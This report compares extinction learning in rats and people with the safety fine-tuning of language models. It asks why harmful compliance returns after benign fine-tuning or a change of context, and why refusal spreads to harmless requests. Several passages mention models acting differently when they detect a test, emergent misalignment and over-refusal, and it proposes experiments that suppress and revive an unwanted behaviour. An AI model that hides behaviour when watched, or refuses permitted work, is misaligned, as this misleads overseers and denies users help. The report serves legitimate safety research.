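# Why suppressed behaviours come back: extinction learning and the safety fine-tuning of language models

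## Conditioning, safety training and the two comparisons

In the psychology of learning, extinction is the decline of a learned response when the outcome that produced it stops occurring. An animal that fears a sound because pain has followed it will lose most of that fear after hearing the sound many times without pain. The loss is often temporary, and the fear can return after a delay, in a new place, or after the animal feels the pain again. Exposure therapy uses the same principle. Patients face what they fear until it frightens them less, and they can relapse in much the same ways. In anxiety disorders, fear also tends to spread from the thing that did harm to things that only resemble it.

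Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face two faults that look similar. They train their models to decline harmful requests, yet harmful behaviour can return when someone trains the model further, even on harmless data, or when the setting of a conversation changes. The same safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Research on extinction may explain these faults or only supply names for them, depending on how closely the training of models matches the training of animals.

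### Conditioning and extinction

In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone and then receives a mild electric shock to its feet. After a few pairings, the rat freezes as soon as the tone begins. The tone is the cue (the "conditioned stimulus"), the shock is the outcome (the "unconditioned stimulus"), and freezing is the learned response. The experimenter then plays the tone repeatedly without the shock, and the freezing fades.

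In classical conditioning, an animal learns what a signal predicts, while in operant conditioning it learns what its own actions bring about. For example, a rat presses a lever because food follows, and gives up some time after the food stops. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found his first case of this kind of extinction by accident, when a pellet dispenser jammed while he was out and the rat kept pressing without getting food. Extinction differs from forgetting because it requires the cue or action to occur without the outcome, whereas forgetting happens while the cue or action is absent.

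Psychologists have long disagreed about what happens to the original learning during extinction. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's account is that extinction undoes the link between tone and shock. Jerzy Konorski, and later John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, held that the old link remains, but the animal learns something new that inhibits the old response. The first account describes erasure, which removes what produced a behaviour, and the second describes suppression, which only stops the behaviour from showing.

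Much of the case for suppression comes from five ways an extinguished response can return. In renewal, a rat that lost its fear in one chamber freezes again when it hears the tone in a different one. In spontaneous recovery, as *ConFER* (2024), a paper on a computational model of relapse, defines it, the fear returns in the extinction context itself after a long delay. In reinstatement, the rat receives a few shocks without the tone and then freezes at the next tone. In rapid reacquisition, new pairings of tone and shock restore the freezing faster than the first pairings created it. This result is common in the laboratory, and *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) also reports it in an artificial network. In resurgence, which concerns actions, a rat that has left a lever for a chain because only the chain now brings food goes back to the lever when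 the chain stops bringing food.

### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment in a text. In pretraining, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text that nobody has labelled as good or bad, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the word that actually comes next more probable. The text includes insults, frauds and dangerous instructions, and a model that has learned to continue text in general can continue these too.

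Safety fine-tuning follows pretraining, usually in the two alignment steps that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The first is supervised fine-tuning on written examples of requests with good answers. When a request is harmful, the good answer is a refusal, and training adjusts the weights to make that refusal more probable. The second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a separate network called the reward model is trained to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model is then adjusted so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. In the version that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes, the model from the supervised stage serves as a fixed reference, and training keeps the new model from drifting too far from it. The same paper notes that this procedure does not fully prevent unsafe answers.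 The limit on drift is one reason to suspect that much of what pretraining put into the weights survives.

Rewards can come from simpler sources than human preference. *AlphaAlign* (2025) combines a safety reward that a program can verify with a helpfulness reward for harmless requests, given only to compliant answers of above-average quality. Without some reward for helpfulness, a model could score perfectly on safety by refusing everything.

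After the original developer has trained a model, others often train it further. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) points out that companies such as OpenAI have offered fine-tuning as a service, while Meta and Alibaba have released the weights of their Llama and Qwen models for others to retrain. Many of these users have no bad intentions and just want a model that knows their products or writes in their house style. Their training is called benign fine-tuning, and the data they use has nothing to do with what the developer tried to suppress.

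### Two comparisons that run in opposite directions

The relapse comparison treats harmful compliance (answering a harmful request) as a response that a model learns in pretraining and that safety fine-tuning extinguishes. If extinction in models resembles extinction in rats, the response survives fine-tuning and we should expect it to return.

In the fear comparison, refusal is the learned response, and safety fine-tuning corresponds to the pairing of tone and shock. The model learns to treat certain requests as dangerous, and refusal spreads to requests that resemble them. The comparison concerns which inputs trigger refusal and how strongly, and does not require that the model feel afraid.

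Safety training thus stands for the therapy in one comparison and for the original fright in the other.

| | Relapse comparison | Fear comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Learned response | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
| Training that instils it | Pretraining | Safety fine-tuning |
| Training that extinguishes it | Safety fine-tuning | Benign fine-tuning |
| Fault to explain | Harmful compliance returns after further training or in a new context | Refusal spreads to harmless requests |
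| Human counterpart | Fear that returns after exposure therapy | Fear of harmless things in anxiety disorders |

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records and then finds that the model answers requests it used to decline. This could be described as the return of an old response (the relapse comparison) or as the extinction of a newer one, refusal (the fear comparison). Both could be true of the same model, but they are separate claims, and someone who is free to choose between them after seeing the result can explain almost any result.

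The relapse comparison is attractive because machine-learning researchers have independently arrived at the psychologists' old dispute. Some of them try to make models "unlearn" particular knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* describes "spurious unlearning neurons", units in a network that acquire new knowledge, which hides the target knowledge but leaves it intact. This is very close to Konorski's view of extinction. *Position* (2026), a critique of how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", distinguishes strict unlearning from methods that make certain outputs less likely, edit particular facts, or train a model to abstain on particular prompts. It adds that one system may combine several of these methods and that the line between suppression and alignment can blur. Most safety fine-tuning belongs with the methods that change what a model will say, so a return of the old behaviour is less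 surprising than it would be after true removal.

### Where the comparisons fit badly

Extinction withholds an outcome, whereas safety training rewards a substitute, penalises a response, or (in supervised fine-tuning) supplies the correct answer and makes it more probable without the model having acted at all. Punishment and rewarding a replacement action are closer to safety training than extinction is. Resurgence therefore looks like the best match for the relapse comparison, because it is the only one of the five forms of return that involves a replacement, although even in resurgence the old action returns because the reward for the new one has stopped. Results from the tone-alone procedure apply to safety training only if responses suppressed in different ways return under similar conditions.

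Pretraining complicates the comparison further because it teaches by prediction. The model was not answering anyone during pretraining, so no food or shock followed its harmful answers. That makes it hard to say what the "outcome" was, and reinstatement cannot be properly tested without one. One researcher might present harmful text with no request attached, another might reward compliance with harmless requests, and each could call the result reinstatement. Machine learning theory does not yet resolve this. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical account of how deleted knowledge can re-emerge after training on benign data. One of its assumptions fails for pretraining, however, so it covers only knowledge that fine-tuning installed, whereas the relapse comparison is mostly about what pretraining installed.

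Another problem with the comparison is that spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart in a language model with frozen weights. A rat changes over several days even if nobody goes near it, but a frozen model gives the same probabilities for the same prompt a year later. In *ConFER*, recovery arises because the association between the context and extinction weakens over days, and nothing in a frozen model weakens. Further training steps could stand in for elapsed time, but they add experience, which an experiment on spontaneous recovery withholds.

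The fear comparison also has a problem with benign fine-tuning. To extinguish the fear of a tone, the experimenter has to play the tone, but benign fine-tuning data contains no harmful requests, which are the cue for refusal. A loss of refusal after such training therefore looks more like forgetting or interference than extinction. The comparison can still hold if some of the harmless requests are similar enough to harmful ones to stand in for them. Whether they are is an empirical question, but if so, the content of the benign data should affect how much refusal is lost.

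### Who has brought conditioning research to alignment

The most direct attempt to connect conditioning with safety training is an online post, *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, by a neuroscientist who has spent 20 years training rats and mice by operant conditioning. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, suggested the exercise. The post lists six proposals, starting with the one the neuroscientist is most enthusiastic about, and extinction comes last.

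The post's top recommendation is to start training early. Newly weaned rats learn arbitrary perceptual tasks more quickly and reliably than adults, so the author would begin training on human feedback as soon as a model can show any recognisably good or bad behaviour, and repeat it throughout. The biological argument applies only in part. The author guesses that mammals evolved to be most malleable while they depend on their parents, and a network has no such inheritance. Developers can still imitate this early malleability by lowering the rate at which the weights change, which the post also recommends. Similarly, extinction lasts unusually well in very young animals. Some researchers take this as a sign of erasure, but others dispute it.

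Two further proposals would make feedback more precise. Animal trainers use a click or a beep to mark the exact moment of a correct action. The equivalent for a model would be feedback on the specific step where its reasoning went wrong. Trainers also show an animal the right choice straight after a mistake, then repeat the trial. Similarly, a model could retry the same prompt, or a person could pick a better answer from the ten the model ranked most likely.

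The remaining proposals are more relevant to behaviour that returns or spreads. A dog that learns to sit in a class at the park may not sit at home, since it cannot tell whether the word, the park or the cookie was the signal. The remedy is to vary everything irrelevant during training. For models this would mean varied prompts and settings, some of them deliberately misleading, and the author connects the problem with models that behave differently when they detect a test. The opposite error is to generalise too far, as when a bird falls ill after eating a monarch butterfly and then avoids all insects. To prevent this, trainers present the dangerous cue and the most similar harmless one in the same session and reward a different response to each, before the first response becomes too well established. The author says only that the application to language models "seems self-evident". *AlphaAlign*'s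 separate reward for helping with harmless requests works on a similar principle, though it does not by itself guarantee that the harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones.

The author illustrates extinction with a puppy that learns not to jump up at people and then lives in a home where nobody enforces the rule. The good behaviour fades, which fits the fear comparison. But the puppy jumped before training suppressed the habit, so the example also fits the relapse comparison. In a second example, a dog steals a whole Thanksgiving turkey after years of good conduct. A large new reward causes the theft, so this is not strictly extinction and is closer to fine-tuning on harmful data.

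The author originally assumed that models keep changing their weights in response to each user, and revised the post after learning that this is uncommon. The warning about extinction now applies only where users do retrain a model. For that case, the post describes weights with three components: a value fixed at deployment, a short-term adjustment that responds quickly to the user and soon decays to zero, and a long-term adjustment that changes and decays slowly. Unlike a model with frozen weights, such a model would change as time passed. It would show something like spontaneous recovery by design, since the effects of the developer's training would return as the user's adjustments decayed. The post reports no experiments on models, and the author, who disclaims expertise in AI, recommends testing early training and marked feedback first.

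Institutional research agendas include related questions but do not address this subject directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a fund that began in 2025. One open question in UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, one of the fund's agendas, is how fast models forget safety constraints during continual fine-tuning and whether theory can put an upper bound on the rate. The agenda lists this among questions on which no prior work was known. Another of its questions is which abilities have critical periods in training, as some do in animal brains, which would bear on the neuroscientist's first proposal. However, the agenda describes the loss of safety constraints as forgetting, which leads to different expectations than extinction does about what remains afterwards. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* covers the biases of people who rate a model's answers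 and how well human auditors catch rare failures.

In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a workshop at the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues complain that current training yields "fragile, shallow alignment". Part of their evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly more broadly. Their four questions cover the target of alignment, the supervision of stronger systems by weaker ones, the effect of AI on human values, and what human feedback measures, but not conditioning.

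It is also absent from the Alignment Project's funders' and grantees' descriptions of their work. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications and 60 awards, and describes three projects, which concern an AI system designed to be safe, the economics of incentives and information, and more predictable training algorithms. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds a mathematical model of misalignment and a study of preference data. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, describes two more. In the one closest to this report's subject, Linglong Kong will test whether a statistical form of continuous fine-tuning can correct emergent misalignment. None of these seven projects is about extinction or fear, but the fund may support such work among the other 53.

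### Prediction and redescription

Calling the return of harmful answers "renewal" explains nothing if the researcher chooses the word after seeing the result. For a prediction to succeed, the researcher would have to define in advance what counts as the cue, the context and the outcome in a model, and state which of the two comparisons applies. The prediction would also have to go beyond what machine-learning researchers already expect. They have known for decades about catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to damage what a network learned before, and this alone implies that benign fine-tuning will weaken safety training.

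The relapse comparison implies more than catastrophic forgetting, which doesn't explain why the older behaviour should survive safety training and then outlast it. If safety training resembles extinction, harmful compliance should return faster than a comparable model that never had the behaviour can learn it. Refusal should also weaken, without any change to the weights, when a request's language, format or preceding instructions differ from those used in safety training. Training across many such variations should reduce this effect. Evidence against the comparison would be that both models learn harmful compliance at the same speed, or that refusal holds up equally well in every context.

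If the fear comparison holds, refusals should decline steadily as requests become less similar to the harmful ones in training, and more steeply if training included harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. Researchers have to choose the measure of similarity before the test, because otherwise they could choose one that makes any pattern of refusals look like a gradient.

Scoring a model's willingness to answer harmful requests separately from its competence at answering them would help to distinguish the two comparisons where they compete. The harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, can rise because refusal has weakened or because an old ability has resurfaced. A model that never learned from pretraining how to make a poison could lose its refusal during benign fine-tuning and still give a useless answer, which would show the extinction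 of refusal without the return of an earlier behaviour.

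## Animal experiments on the return of extinguished behaviour

Researchers can control everything an animal learns about a cue, from its first pairing with shock to the final test. This makes animal experiments a good way to test the main assumption of the relapse comparison, that an old response outlasts the training that suppressed it. A good experiment also includes a control that rules out other explanations for the response's return. A rat that freezes at a tone may be afraid of the chamber, or several shocks may have made it fearful in general.

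Most of the fear experiments use one of two measures. The simpler is the share of time a rat spends freezing. The other is how much the cue interrupts a hungry rat's lever-pressing for food. If the rat presses *a* times during the cue and *b* times in an equal period just before it, the suppression ratio is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A ratio of 0.5 means that the cue had no effect, and a ratio of 0 means that the rat stopped pressing, so a low ratio indicates strong fear.

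### Renewal

In 1983 Bouton and King paired a tone with shock in one chamber, Context A. One group of rats then went through extinction in the same chamber and the other in a different one, Context B. When the rats heard the tone in Context A again, fear returned in those that had lost it in Context B. *Appetitive conditioning is not context specific when learned during extinction*, a later paper, calls this a classic example of renewal. Psychologists label such designs by the contexts of conditioning, extinction and test, so this one is ABA. The contexts are usually chambers that differ in look, smell and floor.

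Context A is also where the rats received their shocks, so they might have been afraid of the chamber rather than the tone. Charles, Moriarty and colleagues, in *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, tested this possibility with 32 rats. Half began extinction one day after conditioning and half 27 days after. Extinction took four sessions in Context B, and on the same days the rats spent time in Context A with neither tone nor shock. On the first test trial, all 16 rats in the short-delay group and 14 of the 16 in the long-delay group froze more to the tone in A than in B. The researchers then paired a new cue, a click, with shock in a third chamber, and played it in A and B. If A had been frightening in itself, or B generally reassuring, the click should have caused more freezing in A, but the rats froze equally in both. Apparently, they had learned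 only that the tone was harmless in Context B.

The same researchers ran an ABC version, testing the rats in a third chamber that they knew but had never associated with the tone. On the first trial, 29 of 32 rats froze more there than in the extinction chamber, but the difference faded quickly, and only 21 did so over all five trials. Renewal therefore does not require a return to the place where the rats learned the fear, though it may fade sooner without one. The age of the memory did not affect renewal in either experiment. However, *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization* (2011) reports that in rats that pressed a lever for food, more training before extinction strengthened both ABA and ABC renewal.

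In the AAB design, conditioning and extinction happen in the same place and only the test happens elsewhere. Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, gave 16 rats 12 pairings of darkness with shock in Context A, then 32 periods of darkness without shock in the same context. Every day the rats spent a second session pressing a lever for food in Context B, so that both chambers were equally familiar. By the last extinction trial, darkness no longer had a reliable effect on lever pressing. In the test that followed, however, darkness suppressed pressing significantly more in Context B than in Context A.

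One explanation is that rats pause when the lights go out in a place where this has never happened before, whether or not they are afraid. Bouton and Ricker found no such pause in an unpublished version of the experiment in which the rats were never shocked. They also replaced the shock with food and counted visits to the food cup, which a startled rat should make less often. Extinction reduced the visits from an average of 10.5 per tone to 0.4, and they became more frequent again in the second context. However, AAB renewal seems less dependable than ABA renewal. Two earlier experiments in the same laboratory had failed to find it, though one had only four rats in the group that could have shown it.

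### Spontaneous recovery

In *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, Anselme and Güntürkün (2026) trace research on extinction back to Ivan Pavlov's dogs. The dogs learned to salivate to a metronome that came before meat powder, and stopped salivating when the powder no longer followed. After a break of minutes to hours, the metronome made them salivate again. Pavlov concluded that the dogs had not forgotten what they first learned. He thought that extinction had inhibited the response, and that inhibition is less stable than the excitation it suppresses.

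In 2002, Gregory Quirk measured how extinguished fear returns over time in rats. According to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, he conditioned the rats and extinguished their fear in the same context, then left different groups in their home cages for up to 14 days. More fear returned after longer waits. The title of Quirk's paper states that memory for extinction "persists following spontaneous recovery", so the return of fear had not erased what the rats learned during extinction.

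The time extinguished fear takes to return varies a good deal between laboratories. Haubrich, Machado and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, made rats afraid of a chamber, gave them one 30-minute extinction session there, and tested them the next day and once more later. Fear had not returned after 7 or 14 days, but it had after 21 and 28. Each group had only six to nine rats. Recovery does not always increase steadily with time. In *Temporal dynamics of recovery from extinction shortly after extinction acquisition*, rats tested one or four hours after extinction froze more than rats tested later, perhaps because a new extinction memory takes several hours to stabilise.

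Charles and colleagues found that rats that had waited 27 days before extinction froze no more than rats that had waited one day. This is evidence against the idea that fear returns because fear memories grow stronger with age, rather than because extinction fails. Fear could also return because the animal's general state has changed, for example through hunger or restlessness. To rule this out, researchers have extinguished two cues in the same rat at different times and then tested both in one session, so that the rat's condition that day cannot explain any difference between the cues.

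Mark Bouton, whose laboratory produced much of the work on renewal, regards spontaneous recovery as renewal caused by the passage of time rather than a change of place. If an animal treats the period of extinction as part of the context, the context changes as time passes. In 1998 Rosas and Bouton studied rats that had learned to avoid a taste. They found that a delay and a change of place had additive effects on the return of the avoidance after extinction, as one would expect if both move the animal away from the extinction context.

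### Reinstatement

Rescorla and Heth reported the reinstatement of fear in 1975. Rescorla and Cunningham (1977), in *The erasure of reinstated fear*, repeated the finding in several forms. In one experiment, rats heard eight tones that ended in shock and then 16 that did not. The next day they received four shocks with no tone, and a day later they heard the tone again. In the group that received no other treatment before the test, the suppression ratio fell from 0.44 at the end of extinction, which is close to no fear, to 0.18. It rose to 0.34 on the second tone, so the reinstated fear was strong but brief.

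The shocks could have made the rats more fearful of any signal. The experimenters could check this with a second group, which had been shown a flashing light that never came before a shock. General sensitisation would have lowered the ratio for this light, but it was 0.40 before the same four shocks and 0.43 after them.

Psychologists disagree about why reinstatement happens. Rescorla and Heth proposed that a conditioned animal has both a link between tone and shock and a representation of the shock itself, and that extinction weakens both. New shocks restore the representation, so whatever remains of the link can produce fear again. Rescorla and Cunningham tested this by presenting another feared cue, a light that had previously been followed by shock, on its own just before the tone. This should have weakened the representation again, and less fear did return, with the ratio falling only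 from 0.42 to 0.33. The "erasure" in their title refers to this removal of the reinstated fear, not of the original learning.

On the other account, the shocks make the animal expect danger in the place where they occur. Bouton and colleagues (2006) point out that shocks in an irrelevant chamber do not reinstate the fear, and that long exposure to the chamber where the shocks occurred, without further shock, prevents reinstatement. In *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus* (2002), time spent in the extinction context without shock weakened reinstatement, as this account predicts. But rats that received their shocks in that context also froze at the cue when tested in a different one, so fear of the chamber where the shocks occurred cannot be the whole explanation.

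The effect also occurs outside fear learning. Anselme and Güntürkün cite work in which rats learned to press a lever for cocaine, stopped when the drug no longer came, and started again after a single injection.

### Rapid reacquisition

Studies of relearning often use the rabbit's third eyelid, which closes over the eye when something threatens it. In *Perseveration of associative strength in rabbit nictitating membrane response conditioning*, Scavio, Ross and McLeod (1983) gave groups of rabbits 0, 3, 15, 45, 150 or 240 pairings of a cue with an event that makes the eyelid close. All of these rabbits then had a ten-day break and 480 extinction trials, in which the cue appeared alone, followed by 240 new pairings. Rabbits with at least 15 early pairings performed substantially better during the new pairings.

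One control group had no early pairings but still received the 480 presentations of the cue alone, so familiarity with the cue cannot account for the faster learning. A second control group received only the final 240 pairings, which shows how rabbits learn without any earlier training.

Experiments are harder to interpret without a control group that never learned the fear. Haubrich and colleagues found that one weak shock restored rats' extinguished fear of a chamber, but they compared rats that had received a drug with rats that had not, so the result could be relearning, reinstatement, or first-time learning. *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* examined sensitisation and earlier experience of shock as alternative explanations. It attributes the fast return of fear to a learned association, and finds no effect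 of the number or length of extinction sessions within the range it tested. However, Haubrich and colleagues note that relearning can be slow when the first conditioning was weak or extinction was very long.

### Resurgence

Leitenberg's laboratory described resurgence in rats around 1970, and Robert Epstein studied it in pigeons in the 1980s. In the usual procedure, as Anselme and Güntürkün describe it, the animal loses the first response through extinction before it learns the replacement. The first response later reappears without having been rewarded since its extinction.

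The main rival explanation for the return of an old response is that animals tend to try many different behaviours when a reward stops. Anselme and Güntürkün describe pigeons that switch, during extinction, to a key that has never produced food. An increase in the old response is therefore weak evidence that past training caused it, unless the animal also has an alternative that was never rewarded. If the animal chooses the old response much more often, its past training must be guiding the choice.

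Anselme and Güntürkün compare resurgence to ABC renewal. While the second response produces food, the food is part of the context in which the first response goes unrewarded. When the food stops, the animal is in effect in a new context, even though it has not left the box.

### Why most researchers think the old learning survives

Of these procedures, only rapid reacquisition gives the animal a new chance to learn that the cue predicts the outcome. If extinction had undone the original link, as Rescorla and Wagner's account holds, a change of chamber or a month in a cage should not have restored it. Most researchers therefore agree with Konorski that extinction adds a second piece of learning, which competes with the first.

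Extinction depends more on context than conditioning does. A rat conditioned in one chamber is often just as afraid of the cue in another, whereas extinction in one chamber carries over poorly. Bouton and Ricker explain this with a diagram of memory in which conditioning links the cue to an expectation of shock. Extinction leaves this link intact and adds a second one, which inhibits the first only when both the cue and the extinction context are present.

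The difference may arise because animals have no reason to examine their surroundings until a prediction fails. When extinction begins, the expected shock does not come, and the animal looks for something that could explain why. Anselme and Güntürkün cite an experiment on pigeons that supports this view. Renewal was strongest for cues whose extinction began just as the context changed, and did not occur when the two events were far apart.

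Haubrich and colleagues provide more direct evidence of two separate memories. When a rat briefly returns to a place it has learned about, the memory can become unstable, and the brain has to make new proteins to keep it. The researchers put rats back in the chamber for three minutes and then injected some of them with cycloheximide, which blocks protein production. Among rats that had learned only fear, those given the drug froze less the next day than those not given it. Among rats that had also gone through extinction, those given the drug froze more. The drug had evidently damaged whichever memory was dominant at the time. This is difficult to explain if extinction only weakens the fear memory, because then the second group would have had no separate extinction memory to lose.

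These results show that some of the original learning survives extinction, but not that all of it does. In the same animal, extinction can partly erase the learning and inhibit what remains. A link that extinction had halved could still produce renewal and faster relearning. By the 1970s, Rescorla thought that extinction could weaken both the link and the representation of the shock while leaving enough for the fear to return.

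### Evidence that extinction sometimes erases

Learning strengthens connections between neurons, and some laboratory procedures can reverse the strengthening if they follow soon enough. Myers, Ressler and Davis, in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, argued in 2006 that extinction may also reverse it when it begins within about an hour of conditioning. Later results have cast doubt on this. Stockhorst and Antov (2016), in *Modulation of Fear Extinction by Stress, Stress Hormones and Estradiol*, list studies that failed to replicate the advantage of immediate extinction and others in which immediate extinction led to more return of fear. Charles and colleagues write that it is now generally accepted that extinction 10 to 15 minutes after conditioning does not last as well as extinction a day later.

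Young animals provide stronger evidence that extinction can erase a fear memory. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* (Malik, Park and Kim, 2023) reviews experiments on rats 18 days old, which correspond roughly to young children. Male rats of this age learn to fear a cue and lose the fear at a normal rate, but afterwards they show no renewal, reinstatement or spontaneous recovery. Kim and Richardson, who reported much of the early evidence, suggested that extinction at this age may erase the fear memory.

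Female rats of the same age showed all three forms of return. The earlier studies had used males, and their findings about infancy apply only to that sex. Malik and colleagues suggest that females may mature faster and so have passed through the same stage earlier.

A lack of relapse does not prove erasure. Young rats might be poor at telling contexts apart, and an animal that does not notice a change of chamber has no reason to show renewal. This explanation is plausible because the hippocampus, a brain region important for learning about places, is still developing at this age. However, when researchers temporarily switched off parts of the hippocampus during extinction in 18-day-old rats, the females still showed renewal and the males still did not. If an immature hippocampus prevented renewal in the males, switching off parts of it should have prevented renewal in the females too.

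In *Perineuronal nets protect fear memories from erasure* (2009), Gogolla, Caroni, Lüthi and Herry proposed a physical reason for the change with age. Perineuronal nets are sheaths of proteins and sugar chains that form around some neurons as an animal matures. In the amygdala, a brain region central to fear, they appear at about the age when extinguished fears begin to return. When the researchers dissolved the nets in adult animals with an enzyme, extinction could erase fears that the animals learned after the treatment. This suggests that the protection depends on the state of the brain when the fear is first learned, as well as on how extinction is carried out later.

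Relapse can also disappear in older animals. In one experiment that Malik and colleagues review, three-month-old mice showed strong reinstatement and eleven-month-old mice showed none. But the older mice had kept more of their fear through extinction, so there was less for the shock to bring back. A researcher who finds no relapse has to check that the response was fully extinguished beforehand.

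This evidence supports only part of the case for early training in the neuroscientist's post on alignment. It suggests that, at least in male rats, the timing of the first learning can determine whether later training removes it or only suppresses it. But the young rats learned and lost their fear in the same early period, whereas a language model usually receives safety training after a very long pretraining. In this respect, the model is closer to an adult rat with an old, well-practised habit.

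### Why relapse may be useful in the wild

Anselme and Güntürkün argue that relapse looks irrational only because of the apparatus. A Skinner box, the chamber with a lever and a food dispenser used in many of these experiments, gives the animal little to do, and once extinction starts it never provides food for a response again. Outside the laboratory, food runs out and comes back. Bumblebees and hummingbirds remember how long ago they visited a flower and time their next visit to the supply of nectar, which resembles spontaneous recovery. An animal that has given up on an area starts searching again after finding a single piece of food, much as a rat resumes pressing the lever after one free pellet. An animal that erased every association that stopped leading to food would have to rediscover the same flowers each time their nectar returned.

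On this view, losing a reward prompts an animal to try harder, try again later or try something else. Trying harder produces the extinction burst, a short rise in responding when the reward first stops. European badgers similarly switch from digging with one foreleg to digging faster with both. Animals that were rewarded only some of the time persist for longer in extinction. This makes sense for predators that often fail, such as the spotted hyena, which succeeds in about 30% of its hunts. Because responses rarely become permanently useless in nature, Anselme and Güntürkün see no reason for evolution to have favoured complete suppression. They note that complete suppression can take hundreds of extinction trials in the laboratory.

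Much of the argument rests on resemblances between laboratory results and behaviour in the wild. Anselme and Güntürkün concede that the case for ABA renewal in nature is not so clear, because a predator is a meaningful danger while the wall of a chamber starts out neutral. One of their examples is the Trinidad guppy, which flees from the surface when an artificial bird passes over and returns to feed once it has gone. The fish may just have been hiding, with no extinction involved. But their account does make testable predictions. Species that live on renewable food such as nectar should show strong spontaneous recovery, while desert rodents that search for windblown seeds should show less. They say the framework would be wrong if ecology made no difference.

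Even if this evolutionary explanation is right, it gives no reason to expect relapse in language models, because they have no ancestors that survived by returning to flowers they had visited before. But renewal may not require natural selection. Anselme and Güntürkün also describe an artificial neural network that controlled a simulated animal in an ABA task. The network showed renewal, although nobody had programmed it to do so or given it an explicit signal that the context had changed. The effect disappeared without experience replay, a method in which the network trains repeatedly on stored records of earlier events. Renewal can therefore arise from the way a system learns, though only with some learning methods.

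### The same experiments with a language model

To run these experiments on a language model, researchers would need to know its training history as well as they know a rat's. The simplest way is to teach the model a new unwanted behaviour in response to a particular kind of request, then suppress that behaviour with safety training. The request serves as the cue, and the context can be the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation.

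| Form of return | Experiment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Teach the behaviour under system prompt A and suppress it under B, then freeze the weights and test under A (ABA) or C (ABC); for AAB, teach and suppress under A and test under B | A second behaviour, taught under another prompt and never suppressed, to check that the test prompt does not encourage bad behaviour in general |
| Spontaneous recovery | No exact version with frozen weights; the nearest substitute is further training on unrelated text between suppression and test | A copy that learned the behaviour, was never suppressed and received the same further training |
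| Reinstatement | Have a fixed line of praise follow the behaviour while teaching it; after suppression, show the praise without the request, then test | A copy that never learned the behaviour and sees the same praise |
| Rapid reacquisition | Count how many examples it takes to teach the behaviour again after suppression | A copy that never learned the behaviour but received the same safety training |
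| Resurgence | Suppress the behaviour, reward refusal in its place, then withdraw that reward without rewarding the old behaviour | A third response that never earned a reward, to check whether answers have only become more varied |

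## Return of fear in human experiments and after therapy

Researchers measure fear in rats through behaviour such as freezing and lever-pressing, but people can also report what they expect. Experiments on human fear therefore record these expectations as well as bodily reactions, and the two measures often lead to different conclusions about whether an extinguished fear has returned. Because people also receive therapy, researchers can study how closely the return of fear in the laboratory is related to relapse after treatment.

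### The standard human experiment

A volunteer sees two harmless images, such as a blue square and a yellow one, many times in mixed order. A mild electric shock often follows one of them (the threat cue) and never follows the other (the safe cue). During extinction both images appear without shock. Shocks make people tense in general, so researchers measure learned fear as the difference between a person's responses to the two cues.

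Most laboratories measure skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Some measure how strongly people blink at a sudden noise, because this startle response is stronger in someone who is afraid. Volunteers may also rate how much they expect a shock or how afraid they feel.

A later phase tests whether the fear returns, using designs adapted from the animal experiments. The volunteer usually comes back the next day to be tested for spontaneous recovery, and the setting of the images changes to test for renewal. The shocks resume without the images to test for reinstatement, or paired with the threat cue to test for reacquisition.

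Albayrak, Jablonski and colleagues (2023), in *Fear conditioning is preserved in very preterm-born young adults*, tested 68 people in this way, 37 of them born very prematurely. On the first day, shock followed two of three colours, and only one of these two then went through extinction. By the end of extinction, skin conductance responses to that colour no longer differed from responses to the safe one. The next day they differed again, and the extinguished colour at first produced as strong a response as the colour that had not been extinguished. The difference from the safe colour disappeared later in the same session. After some unannounced shocks, responses to both threat colours were again higher than to the safe one, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons.

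The same volunteers' skin conductance indicated that their fear went away with extinction and came back overnight, but their ratings indicated that it persisted. After extinction they still rated the threat colours as more frightening and less pleasant than the safe one, and they continued to do so on the second day.

Extinction can also fail on every measure a study uses. *Investigating the relationship between intolerance of uncertainty and threat extinction learning* (Steggles, Biagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-day experiment with 101 people. Skin conductance, anxiety ratings and expectancy ratings all showed that participants learned to fear the threat cue, but none of these measures showed extinction, so the experiment could not show a return of fear on the second day.

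### Spontaneous recovery across 242 studies

The largest survey of this work is *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which screened several thousand articles and kept 242. It does not report what share of these found that fear recovered, or the average size of the recovery. Nearly every study added its own manipulation, such as a drug, a night without sleep or an unusual form of extinction, which left too few standard experiments to average.

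The effect of time is less clear in people than in Gregory Quirk's rats, which recovered more fear the longer they waited. Anderson and colleagues tentatively conclude that recovery in people is strongest about a day after extinction and weaker later. Two of the studies they review found less recovery after two or four weeks than after one day. A third, with 219 people, found no effect of delay over three months. Another found much more recovery after a week than on the day of extinction, which would fit a rise over the first day followed by a slow decline. But only ten studies examined the delay directly, and at least one of them tested the same people twice, so the first test may have affected the second.

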